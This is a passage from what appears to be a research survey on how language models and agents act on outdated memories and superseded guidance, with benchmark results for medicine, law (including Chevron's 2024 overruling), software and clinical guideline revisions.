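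Memory stores that retire a fact only when a new value arrives for the same subject and relation would miss most implied changes, since a note about a cast doesn't replace a note about a bicycle. CUPMem therefore has a model consider which other parts of the user's life the news might affect, then marks old notes about those parts as outdated. This worked well for direct questions but much less well for practical requests, where the model still had to plan around the change. *TRACE* (2026), which looks for stored memories that each new event might affect, reached 39% on a composite score for the implied changes in STALE, compared with 18% for the strongest rival memory method.

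Models can also miss that a change to one fact makes another outdated, even when the conversation states the connection. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, use statements such as "Since we have 1600 annotators, we'll need 5 external annotators". If the first number changes, the second has to be recalculated. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method they tried gave the current answer to 20.5% of their questions. Their own system, which records how facts depend on each other and flags the dependent ones for rechecking, reached 36.3%. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) applies the same idea to approvals, which lapse when anything they depend on changes.

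Fan and colleagues also examined an older benchmark in which the prompt contained all the necessary evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and language-model judges attributed 16 of those failures to using an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human annotators attributed fewer failures to this cause, so 16 is probably an upper estimate.

### Correct values that agents leave unused

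Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured the gap between retrieving a value and acting on it. In one task, a customer and an agent agree on a partial refund and change the amount in a later session. In another session, the agent is asked to make the payment, and it succeeds only if it pays the latest amount. Other tasks involve server settings and appointments.

An embedding retriever gave GPT-4.1 mini the latest value in 55 episodes. The agent acted on it in 30 and didn't use it in the other 25. The true number of failures may be somewhat lower than 25, because the scoring program missed some values that the agent had used in a different format. A human annotator checked 100 episodes from the benchmark and disagreed with the program on seven, each time because the program had missed a value the agent used.

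"Unused" also covers several kinds of behaviour. The retriever often returned the old and new values together, without dates. The agent then sometimes picked the old value, sometimes averaged the two, and sometimes asked which was right. Averaging a $20 refund and a $40 refund would produce a $30 payment that nobody agreed to, but asking may be the best response to two undated amounts.

Newer models still had the problem. On the refund tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 75% of cases with the retriever and in 100% with a store that overwrites old values. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of cases even with a full transcript, because it sometimes quoted the remembered amounts and then asked for a supervisor's approval. It objected that the only record of the change was its own messages confirming what the user had claimed. This counts as a failure on a benchmark that measures completed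 payments, but a shop might want this caution before paying a larger refund.

### Repairs before and after the model acts

Hu and Ramachandran compared three ways of presenting the same conflict. The table gives the share of correct actions.

| What the prompt contains | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values, unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both values, with source and date | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
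| Current value only | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding the source and date helped every model, by about 30 points for the two smaller models and more than 50 for the two larger ones. Removing the outdated value beforehand worked at every size, but the researchers already knew which value was outdated, and a real system has to work it out. A program that keeps only the newest item would make the same mistake as the 8B model when an old note has a false later date. For a room booking, it is safer to let the calendar override any note, whatever their dates.

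Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made things worse. Marking the correct item as authoritative cut reliance on a note dated one day after it by 42 points for the 4B model and 33 for the 8B model, but barely helped the two smaller models.

Xu and colleagues also found that a general warning that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Placing an instruction to read the documentation next to the user's request raised success to 99%, but only if the documentation contained the answer. Making the agent read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% without it. This check took more than twice as many model calls as a task with valid experience.

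Checking a written plan is harder, because the plan may depend on an old fact that it never states. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, describe a list of weekend ideas that still suits Seattle after the user has moved to Austin. If the list never says where the user lives, a program that checks its claims one by one finds nothing to correct. Their method starts from the changed facts and checks whether the draft fits each new value. On STALE, it raised the score of a system built on Claude Sonnet 5 from 39.5% to 73.6%. It also rewrote 80% of replies in a test where nothing had changed, mostly by adding questions to confirm facts. A restricted version rewrote only 3% of those replies and still scored 72.3% on STALE.

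For actions, Ren and Zhang save the lookup that produced a note along with its result. Before paying the friend again, the agent repeats the search for the phone number, and if it now leads to a different account, the agent works out the payment again. With this check, actions on the wrong target fell from 143 to one. After a change, the agent also succeeded slightly more often than an agent with no memory (70.6% against 68.9%), and its cost per success was about a quarter lower.

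Whether an agent should check a stored note before acting on it depends on what it could lose by acting. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two parcels going to the same stored address, one with routine printed documents and the other with something valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, a reliable check costs $1, and cancelling a shipment costs $2. Checking first costs $1.20 on average: $1 for the check plus a 10% chance of paying $2 to cancel. If the documents are worth $5, sending them unchecked loses $0.50 on average, so the agent should send them without checking. For a $1,000 laptop, the average loss is $100, so the agent should check first.

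Wang and colleagues built a program that makes this comparison before each action. In a simulated set of tools, it cut the cost of checking by 34% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information. Neither the program nor the policy approved a harmful action. When they moved the core of the program to a second set of apps, it cut the cost by 21%, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks.

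## One outdated document against a correct answer: reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy

The agents in the previous tests had the current value in the prompt and still acted on an old note. Ahmed and colleagues study prompts that contain only the outdated text, so the current fact is available only in the model's parametric knowledge.

The benchmark has 317 reversals of official guidance: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each comes with a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and dated official sources. The "document" that the model receives is only one sentence long. It is based on one of these sources and gives a year and a recommended course of action.

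### Chevron before and after June 2024

The *Chevron* doctrine, whose reversal Ahmed and colleagues describe, shows how such a test works. From 1984, it governed how US federal courts treated a government agency's reading of a law. If Congress had clearly settled the question in the law, the court applied it as written. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible agency reading, even if the judges would have read the law differently.

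The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now use their own judgement and may not defer to an agency simply because a law is ambiguous.

Suppose someone asks today whether a federal court must accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous law. A model with up-to-date training answers no. The person then repeats the question but adds a sentence such as "Retrieved documentation from 2020: defer to the agency's permissible reading." If the model now answers yes, it has abandoned a correct answer because of a text that was accurate in 2020.

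Even this reversal is partial, because the U.S. Supreme Court left standing the earlier decisions that had used *Chevron* to uphold particular agency actions, including the Clean Air Act holding in *Chevron* itself. A text from 1984 can therefore be outdated about the method courts use but still correct about the result of the case. Ahmed and colleagues allow only one current and one superseded answer per question, which suits complete reversals better than partial ones.

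### The poisoning rate

The poisoning rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a document but fails to answer correctly after receiving the outdated one. As a formula:

*P* = (1 / |*E*|) × Σ 1[*a*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ], summed over the questions *i* in *E*

Here *E* is the set of questions the model got right without a document, |*E*| is their number, *a*ᵢ is the model's answer with the outdated document, and *y*ᵢ is the current answer. The bracket is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match. For example, Llama-3.1-70B got 75 of the 100 legal questions right without a document and got 26 of those wrong when given the outdated one, so its rate is 26/75, or 35%.

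| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |

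The same model had both the lowest and the highest rate, 17% and 91%, so the subject matters at least as much as the choice of model. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in medicine but better in software. Unlike the models in the code test by Weng and colleagues, these models already knew the current answers, which may be why outdated software documents misled them less often.

GPT-5.5 had the current answer to nearly all the medical questions, so weak knowledge does not explain why one outdated document reversed 74 of its 83 correct answers (89%). The share reversed was much smaller in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), although the last two samples are very small.

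Many models have more trouble knowing the new guidance in the first place. Without any document, the twelve models in the main medical test correctly answered 88% to 100% of questions about long-settled reversals, but only 61% to 90% of those about recent ones. The recent questions may also be harder in other ways. The poisoning rate excludes questions whose answers the model didn't know, so it understates how often someone would receive outdated advice.

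Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers as current, superseded or unclear, and anything other than current counted as a failure. Its grades matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers. The two human annotators had initially agreed on only 76%, so some of these answers were hard to classify.

### A document's presence and an instruction to follow it

The prompt used to produce the rates in the table pushed the models towards the wrong answer in two ways. It falsely introduced the outdated sentence as the "most current retrieved documentation", and it told the model to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues don't give the exact wording of GPT-5.5's prompt, but they used the same instruction throughout their behavioural tests, so it probably contributed to that model's 74 lost answers too.

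To separate the label from the instruction, they tested all four combinations on the medical questions with the two smaller models.

| Label on the document | Told to follow it? | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year only | no | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" | no | 61% | 34% |
| Year only | yes | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" | yes | 76% | 66% |

The first row gives the best estimate of how an outdated document affects answers just by being present. About a third of the correct answers changed, although nobody had told the models to trust the document. With only 51 and 53 questions, the true rates could be anywhere from about 25% to 51% for Qwen and 20% to 43% for Llama, but even the lowest of these rates would be worrying for medical advice.

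The instruction roughly doubled the damage, turning 19 more correct answers wrong in each model and correcting none. The false label had a clear effect only on Qwen, and only without the instruction.

The pattern was weaker in law, software and platform policy than in medicine. With a neutral prompt, the outdated document overturned 29% to 44% of Qwen's correct answers and 15% to 17% of Llama's. With the label and the instruction, the rates were 35% to 62% for Qwen and 20% to 42% for Llama, though Llama's rate on legal questions rose only from 17% to 20%. Ahmed and colleagues did not report this comparison for GPT-5.5 or the 70B and 72B models, so it is unclear how many correct answers those models would have kept with a neutral prompt.

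Ahmed and colleagues report that models followed current evidence in 97% to 100% of trials. This figure covers only medical questions that the model had failed to answer correctly by itself, and only the instructed prompt. The same instruction also makes models accept most outdated recommendations.

Recognising a doubtful document did not protect the models either. In a separate prompt, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated medical texts "uncertain" and one "superseded", and 86 of the 87 current texts "current". When told to follow the documents, it still failed on 36 of 49 questions for which it had labelled the outdated text uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues stress that Qwen rarely identified the replacement itself. Used as a warning, though, its labels would have flagged 77 outdated texts with only one false alarm, perhaps because the outdated texts had older dates. Llama-3.1-8B's labels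 were much less useful, because it labelled 39 of the 87 current texts superseded as well as every outdated one.

### Wrong context of any age

Like HoH, this benchmark does not isolate the effect of a document's age, because it lacks documents that were always false for comparison. Other experiments suggest that models readily accept those too.

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and school arithmetic. Some prompts included a claim attributed to a document. When a model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, the model kept its answer only 31% of the time on average. When the model's answer was wrong and the document's was right, the model switched to the document's answer about 90% of the time.

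Training could make models more sceptical of wrong claims, but also of valid corrections. After training on a mixture of right and wrong claims, Qwen3-8B kept its correct answers against a wrong claim 67% of the time, up from 18%, but it accepted only 65% of valid corrections, down from 92%. That drop is a serious problem for a system that uses retrieval to bring a model up to date.

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls it context compliance when a model follows the supplied text even though the text conflicts with what the model learned in training. In a typical case, a model is given a passage asserting that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and repeats the claim. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions about common misconceptions, each with the misconception as its only context, and it answered 15% correctly. They present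 this as a worst case. They didn't ask the same questions without context, so the 15% doesn't measure how many correct answers the model lost because of the false context.

They then had the model write down the answer the context implied and the answer it would give from its own knowledge, compare the two, identify the claim behind any disagreement, and check that claim against established history or science before answering. Accuracy on the misconceptions rose to 62%.

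This procedure works poorly against outdated evidence. The researchers tested it on another set of questions, with altered times in the supplied passages. It scored 71.3% and ordinary RAG scored 68.8%, a difference within the margin of error. It also cut accuracy on unaltered passages from 84.9% to 67.2%. A superseded guideline may be especially hard to catch this way because it doesn't contradict established science as plainly as a myth about knuckles does.

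### When the user wants the older answer

Whether following an outdated document is a mistake depends on the request. A model should give a 2019 memo's answer when a lawyer asks what the memo says about deference to agencies, but it should give current law when a client is deciding whether to sue next month. Ahmed and colleagues instructed models to follow the documentation over prior knowledge, which is closer to the lawyer's request, so part of the increase from 37% to 75% reflects compliance with that instruction.

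The instruction is still reasonable to test. Developers often tell an assistant to rely on the company's documents because the model's own knowledge of the company may be wrong or missing. They probably don't want the assistant to repeat a withdrawn medical recommendation without comment. A better reply to the *Chevron* question would be "The document says that courts must defer, but the Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024."

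*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes a grading scheme that would give credit for this. The scheme checks whether the cited authority supports each important legal claim on the date in question, and separately scores whether the system was right to answer, narrow the claim, warn the user or abstain. Ahmed and colleagues' three labels are cruder, but this affects few of their results, because in the test with the document labels, 33 of Qwen's 36 failures and 32 of Llama's 35 were answers that simply gave the superseded recommendation.

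Sometimes only the older text gives the right answer. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) has 1,670 test items built from Thai court decisions and grades answers by the law in force when the court decided. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model agreed with the court when given the older text, but wrongly answered that the sister should receive the money when given the current text.

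This problem is the reverse of the one Ahmed and colleagues describe, and it is common in law. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked cite law that has since changed.

Using the wrong version of the law lowered scores by a fairly small amount on average. Thirteen open models scored 0.25 points lower out of 10 when they received the current text of an amended section instead of the text in force at the time. The whole drop came from amendments that changed the rule at issue, which lowered scores by 0.45 points, while amendments that changed only the wording had no effect. For repealed law, the drop was 0.79 points, because there was no current text to supply.

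The share of answers that agreed with the court's verdict also changed little, from 59.2% with the right text to 57.6% with the current text of amended law. Ahmed and colleagues found much larger effects, partly because their documents state the recommendation outright. A Thai statute has to be applied to the facts of a case, and the models often failed at that even with the right text. Checking citations would not reveal the problem, since the models mostly cited the right section numbers in both conditions.

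### The same text on two dates

In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question. They used 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each prompt contained the old recommendation and asked the model to choose between the old and new answers. In the *Chevron* example, the right choice would be the old rule for a question dated 1 June 2024 and the new rule for one dated 1 July.

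They measured how much a model's behaviour changed between the two dates:

*G* = share of old answers while the text is valid − share of old answers after its replacement

A model scores 1 if it always switches correctly and 0 if it ignores the date, whichever answer it gives. The researchers also ran two versions that stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

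| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave dates but no expiry date, the 72B Qwen model made six of the 50 required switches and the 70B Llama model made seven. When the prompt included an expiry date, Qwen made all 50 whether the date was in a sentence or a table, while Llama made 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. The smaller models improved much less, so adding an expiry date would not fix the problem in every system.

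Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can apply an explicit validity rule but don't reliably infer the same rule from dates. This is true, but the comparison is a little unfair because the dates alone don't contain the rule. A text from 2020 and a question from July 2024 don't imply that anything changed in between, so the model has to recall that *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, and when. If the prompt gives the date the text stopped being valid, the model only has to compare two dates.

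The models could also have scored low with dates alone without giving outdated answers. A model that chose the new answer on both dates would score zero, even though it would be right about the present. The years in StaleBench's memory notes worked much better, but there the model could compare an old note with a newer one.

### Swapping the date inside the model

To find out how a stated validity period affects the answer, Ahmed and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The next layer works from those numbers. The experiment had four steps:

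1. Take two prompts that differ only in the date of the question, one before the change in guidance and one after it.
2. Run the model on the prompt with the earlier date and save the activations at that date.
3. Run it on the prompt with the later date, but replace the activations at the date with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves back towards the old answer.

The preference moved by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Logits are the raw scores a model converts into probabilities for its possible answers, and a shift of 7.82 multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by about 2,500. Replacing the activations at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

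These figures nearly equal the 23.07 and 7.78 logits from changing the date in the prompt itself. The match is not very surprising, because the researchers made the swap at the start of the network, where the activations at the date contain little besides the date. Since the prompts were otherwise identical, the swap was almost the same as typing in the other date.

At least three quarters of the date's effect on the answer was present by layer 39 in Llama and layer 63 in Qwen, at the position from which the model produces its answer. Attention, the part of a layer that carries information from one token to another, accounted for most of the early influence. The same attention components affected ordinary comparisons of two dates and decisions about whether a number exceeds a threshold. Ahmed and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models use a general ability to compare quantities rather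 than a dedicated mechanism for outdated facts.

The experiment explains the models' successes better than their failures. It used at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched answers correctly. The models also picked from listed options instead of writing freely. The experiment doesn't show why the same models ignore dates if the prompt doesn't state when the information stops being valid, or why they abandon correct answers in the main test.

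In a separate experiment with a smaller Qwen model, the researchers tried to restore the correct answers by pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with current answers. This recovered at most two of 14 lost medical answers and one of 14 legal ones, no better than pushing them in random directions.

### Putting newer documents first

A system can also try to keep the outdated text away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker on a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question. It took the four documents most similar to the question and scored each one:

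score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The table gives the poisoning rates with ordinary retrieval, then with the re-ranker.

| Questions and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
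| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. That is a real gain for a simple rule, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. These rates appear to cover all the questions, including those the model would have missed without a document, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

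The re-ranker's improvement mostly disappeared when the documents had no dates. When the dates were wrong, it never selected the current document in any domain, which was worse than ordinary retrieval. In an idealised trial, a stricter recency rule had reduced poisoned answers to zero, from 16 of 66 for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for Claude, but only because the current document was correctly dated.

### Rulings that a later court has overruled

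Case law is especially difficult for this kind of filter because the opinion that overrules a case is a separate document. The text of the *Chevron* opinion has not changed since 1984, so a system has to find the later opinion and recognise which case it overrules.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested the second of these steps on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later case explicitly overrules the earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later opinion, with a median length of 17,607 words, and asked three questions about each pair.

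| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which case or cases did this opinion overrule? | 73% | 71% |
| Did this opinion overrule the earlier case? | 42% | 75% |
| Did the earlier case overrule this one? | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores on the last question are weak evidence of legal understanding. A model can answer it from the years alone, since an earlier decision can't overrule a later one, and a model that always answered no would also score 100%. The second question is more revealing. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 answered no in 55 cases and Gemini answered "unknown" in 131. Gemini's abstentions are safer for a lawyer than GPT-5's false claims that a precedent still stands.

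Some answers marked wrong on the first question were partly right. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, for example, and a model that named only one received no credit. GPT-5 scored 82% on opinions since 1954 and 35% on those before 1882, though only 17 pairs came from the earliest period. These models are more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The task does show that a model can miss the announcement of a change even when it is in the context.

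Outdated precedents have also reached users of commercial products. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, a figure that covers many kinds of error. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion regulations as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled the case behind it in 2022. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) reports that earlier legal systems tended to invent citations, while those with retrieval more often cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete.

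A wrong answer about a changed law doesn't always come from a retrieved document. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity on contract law. All three did well on settled principles but much worse on changes made by a 2018 amendment. The test could not show whether the old rules came from training or from search results. Asking the question without a document, as Ahmed and colleagues did, makes it possible to distinguish the two.

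Some developers avoid the risk by limiting what the system can search. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a tool that omits general case law search because it could return opinions that are no longer good law. The tool instead searches earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives, and some of these contain alerts about overruled cases.

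## Revised clinical guidelines: noticing a change without applying it fully

A medical assistant may retrieve both an old treatment recommendation and the guideline that revised it. Choosing the newer text is then not enough, because a revision often keeps most of the old advice and changes a dose, an age limit or a condition. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, October 2026) tests this with ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 revised recommendations. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single outdated text on its own could reverse most of a model's correct medical answers, but in ChronoEvo's main test the model also receives evidence from the new guideline.

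The revisions come from 308 pairs of older and newer guidelines. GPT-5 compared the texts in each pair, wrote out the old and new recommendations with supporting passages, and checked them against the guidelines in a separate step. The tested model receives the clinical topic, the old recommendation with its year, and passages from the updated guideline with their year. It is instructed to update the recommendation directly and concisely. The prompt does not include the new recommendation, which serves as the answer key.

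### One revision and three grades

ChronoEvo builds on guideline histories that Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. One example concerns rectal cancer. Many patients have radiotherapy and chemotherapy before surgery, and sometimes doctors can find no tumour after this treatment, which they call a complete clinical response. Under watch-and-wait, doctors monitor these patients closely instead of operating.

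The Spanish guideline *SEOM-GEMCAD-TTD clinical guidelines for localized rectal cancer (2021)* did not formally recommend watch-and-wait, reserving it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 version states that, after a well-documented complete response, watch-and-wait controls the cancer about as well as surgery, and that doctors should present it as an option.

Zeng and colleagues give each answer three separate grades:

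- Recognition: the answer reflects the direction or meaning of the change.
- Clinical correctness: the answer is consistent with the new recommendation.
- Full incorporation: the answer includes every clinically important part of the revision, such as the patients it covers, the doses and the strength of the advice.

The answers below are invented, with the grades they would probably receive.

| Answer | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
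|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve watch-and-wait for clinical trials and selected patients. | no | no | no |
| Offer watch-and-wait after radiotherapy and chemotherapy. | yes | no | no |
| Watch-and-wait may be considered after a well-documented complete response. | yes | yes | no |
| Present watch-and-wait as an option after a well-documented complete response. | yes | yes | yes |

The second answer drops the condition that the tumour has disappeared. The third keeps the condition but weakens the advice from "should" to "may". A blended answer might present watch-and-wait as an option after a complete response, but only within a clinical trial, combining the new rule with the old restriction.

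HoH measured awareness with a separate question, but Zeng and colleagues assigned all three grades to the same answer. An answer can hardly incorporate a change fully without reflecting it, so almost any imperfect model will recognize changes more often than it fully incorporates them. Zeng and colleagues stress that they found this gap in all 14 models they tested, but its size is the more useful result because the definitions make some gap unsurprising.

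### Larger models and the same gap

The table shows six of the 14 models. The gap is recognition minus full incorporation, in percentage points.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% | 34.5 |
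| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |

Larger models generally scored better, but the gap barely narrowed within a model family. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3's full incorporation by 4.7 points and reduced its gap by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Medical training didn't close the gap either, since MedGemma-27B did about as well as general models of similar size.

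The gap between recognizing revisions and fully incorporating them is a poor measure of progress, though, because it doesn't shrink when a model improves equally on both. Llama-3.1-70B fully incorporated 8.9 percentage points more of the revisions than the 8B version, but its recognition rate was higher by nearly as much. Correctness and completeness matter more to a patient. GPT-5.6 Sol left 22% of updates incomplete, compared with 42% for Qwen3-4B. Its answers were clinically incorrect 8% of the time, compared with 20%, but 8% is still high when the prompt contains the new evidence.

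GPT-5 graded the answers. To check its grades, two surgeons independently assessed 300 answers, including extra examples of some types of revision, and then settled their disagreements. They judged that 277 answers recognised the change, 156 incorporated it fully and 238 were clinically correct. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 (42%) were clinically incorrect. The other 83 left something out but were still consistent with the new guidance.

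GPT-5 graded slightly more leniently than the surgeons, rating 57.3% of the same answers as complete, compared with 52.0% for the surgeons. The surgeons judged each answer against a key that GPT-5 had written, so their check tests the grading more than the key.

### Mostly omissions, not old advice

Old advice causes only a small part of this problem. Of Qwen3-4B's answers, 5.9% kept outdated content and 4.5% mixed incompatible parts of the old and new recommendations. Together, these faults could explain at most 10.4 percentage points of the 41.5% of updates that were incomplete, so about three quarters or more of the incomplete answers had some other fault. Common ones were missing conditions, partly applied changes, advice of the wrong strength and advice for the wrong group of patients.

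ChronoEvo is thus better evidence that models restate new guidance incompletely than that old guidance displaces it. The test may also have caused some of the omissions, because the prompt asked for a concise answer while the grading required every important detail. In addition, GPT-5 verified the answer key against the full guideline, but the tested model saw only selected passages, and Zeng and colleagues describe no check that these passages contained every detail in the key.

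A direct test of the old recommendation's effect would give models the new evidence with and without that recommendation. ChronoEvo tests models with both, with only the old recommendation, and with neither, but not with only the new evidence.

Models can also fail to apply guidance when no old version is present. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, turned 32,155 recommendations into conversations between patients and doctors. Eight models identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations when a conversation contained them, but followed only 22% to 63% when they had to write the reply. GPT-5 followed the most. As in HoH, the two tasks differ in difficulty, but outdated evidence can't explain this gap.

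The type of revision may also matter. Of the 73 replacements in ChronoEvo, where a new recommendation takes the place of an old one, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% but fully incorporated only 41.1%. It did best on removals, where the new guideline withdraws advice, fully incorporating 72.0%. Removals may be easier because the answer only has to state that doctors should no longer do something, whereas a replacement requires all the details of the new treatment.

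Length had a clear effect across all revisions. When the new recommendation was one standard deviation longer, the odds of full incorporation fell by about half, which would lower a rate of 58.5% to about 40%. The overall differences between the twelve types of revision could be due to chance (*P* = 0.068), so the result for replacements is less certain than the size of its gap suggests.

Old content survived most often when the revision adjusted an existing recommendation:

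| Type of revision | Answers that kept outdated content |
|---|---|
| Change in strength or certainty | 10.7% |
| Extension to more patients | 10.6% |
| Restriction to fewer patients | 9.2% |
| New recommendation | 3.0% |

This makes sense, because the treatment stays the same in such revisions and the old wording still looks nearly right. But new recommendations are a poor comparison, since the earlier guideline usually has no matching advice for a model to repeat. These recommendations make up almost a third of the benchmark, so they also lower the overall rate of 5.9%.

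Zeng and colleagues then explicitly told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over conflicting or outdated guidance. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers and blends from 4.5% to 2.7%, while clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation barely changed, rising from 58.5% to 59.3%. The instruction targeted outdated content, which most of the incomplete answers didn't contain. Asking the model to list every condition, dose and patient group before answering would address the more common errors, but the researchers did not test this.

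### Contradictory abstracts about medicines

Medical searches also return research papers that disagree, often with no statement that one replaces another. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, studied this with official Australian leaflets on 1,476 medicines. They asked language models six questions about each medicine, such as how to take it and what side effects it has, and used the leaflet's text as the correct answer. The models had to answer from abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, taken from PubMed, a database of medical research.

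For each question, the researchers gathered up to 20 abstracts and gave a model five of them. A classifier estimated how strongly sentences in different abstracts contradicted each other. One version of the prompt contained the most contradictory abstracts, another the least contradictory, and a third the ones most similar to the question. The scores below measure the word overlap between an answer and the leaflet, on a scale from 0 to 1.

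| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-3 (0.27B) | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.118 | 0.114 |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered the score by 18.2% on average, but the drop in their own figures is about 12%. Most of that drop also occurs with the least contradictory abstracts, probably because those abstracts are less relevant to the question. Going from the least to the most contradictory abstracts lowers the average score by only about 4%.

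Counting shared words is a crude way to measure medical accuracy. "Take this with food" and "do not take this with food" share most of their words but give opposite advice. The scores are also low throughout, perhaps because research abstracts rarely contain leaflet-style answers to patients' practical questions.

The study provides even less evidence about the effect of an abstract's age. The classifier found more contradictions among recent abstracts than among those from before 2000, so the contradictory set was not simply a set of outdated abstracts. The ranking for the "most similar" set also gave extra weight to newer abstracts, which mixes the effects of recency and relevance. The researchers did not count how often a model blended two incompatible claims.

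When the disagreement between guidelines is real, hiding one side can mislead the reader. *ARCagent* (2026) deals with chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), on which official guidelines contradict each other. Its system stores both coexisting and superseded guidelines and looks for conflicts during retrieval, instead of returning only the best match.

### Knowing which guideline applied when

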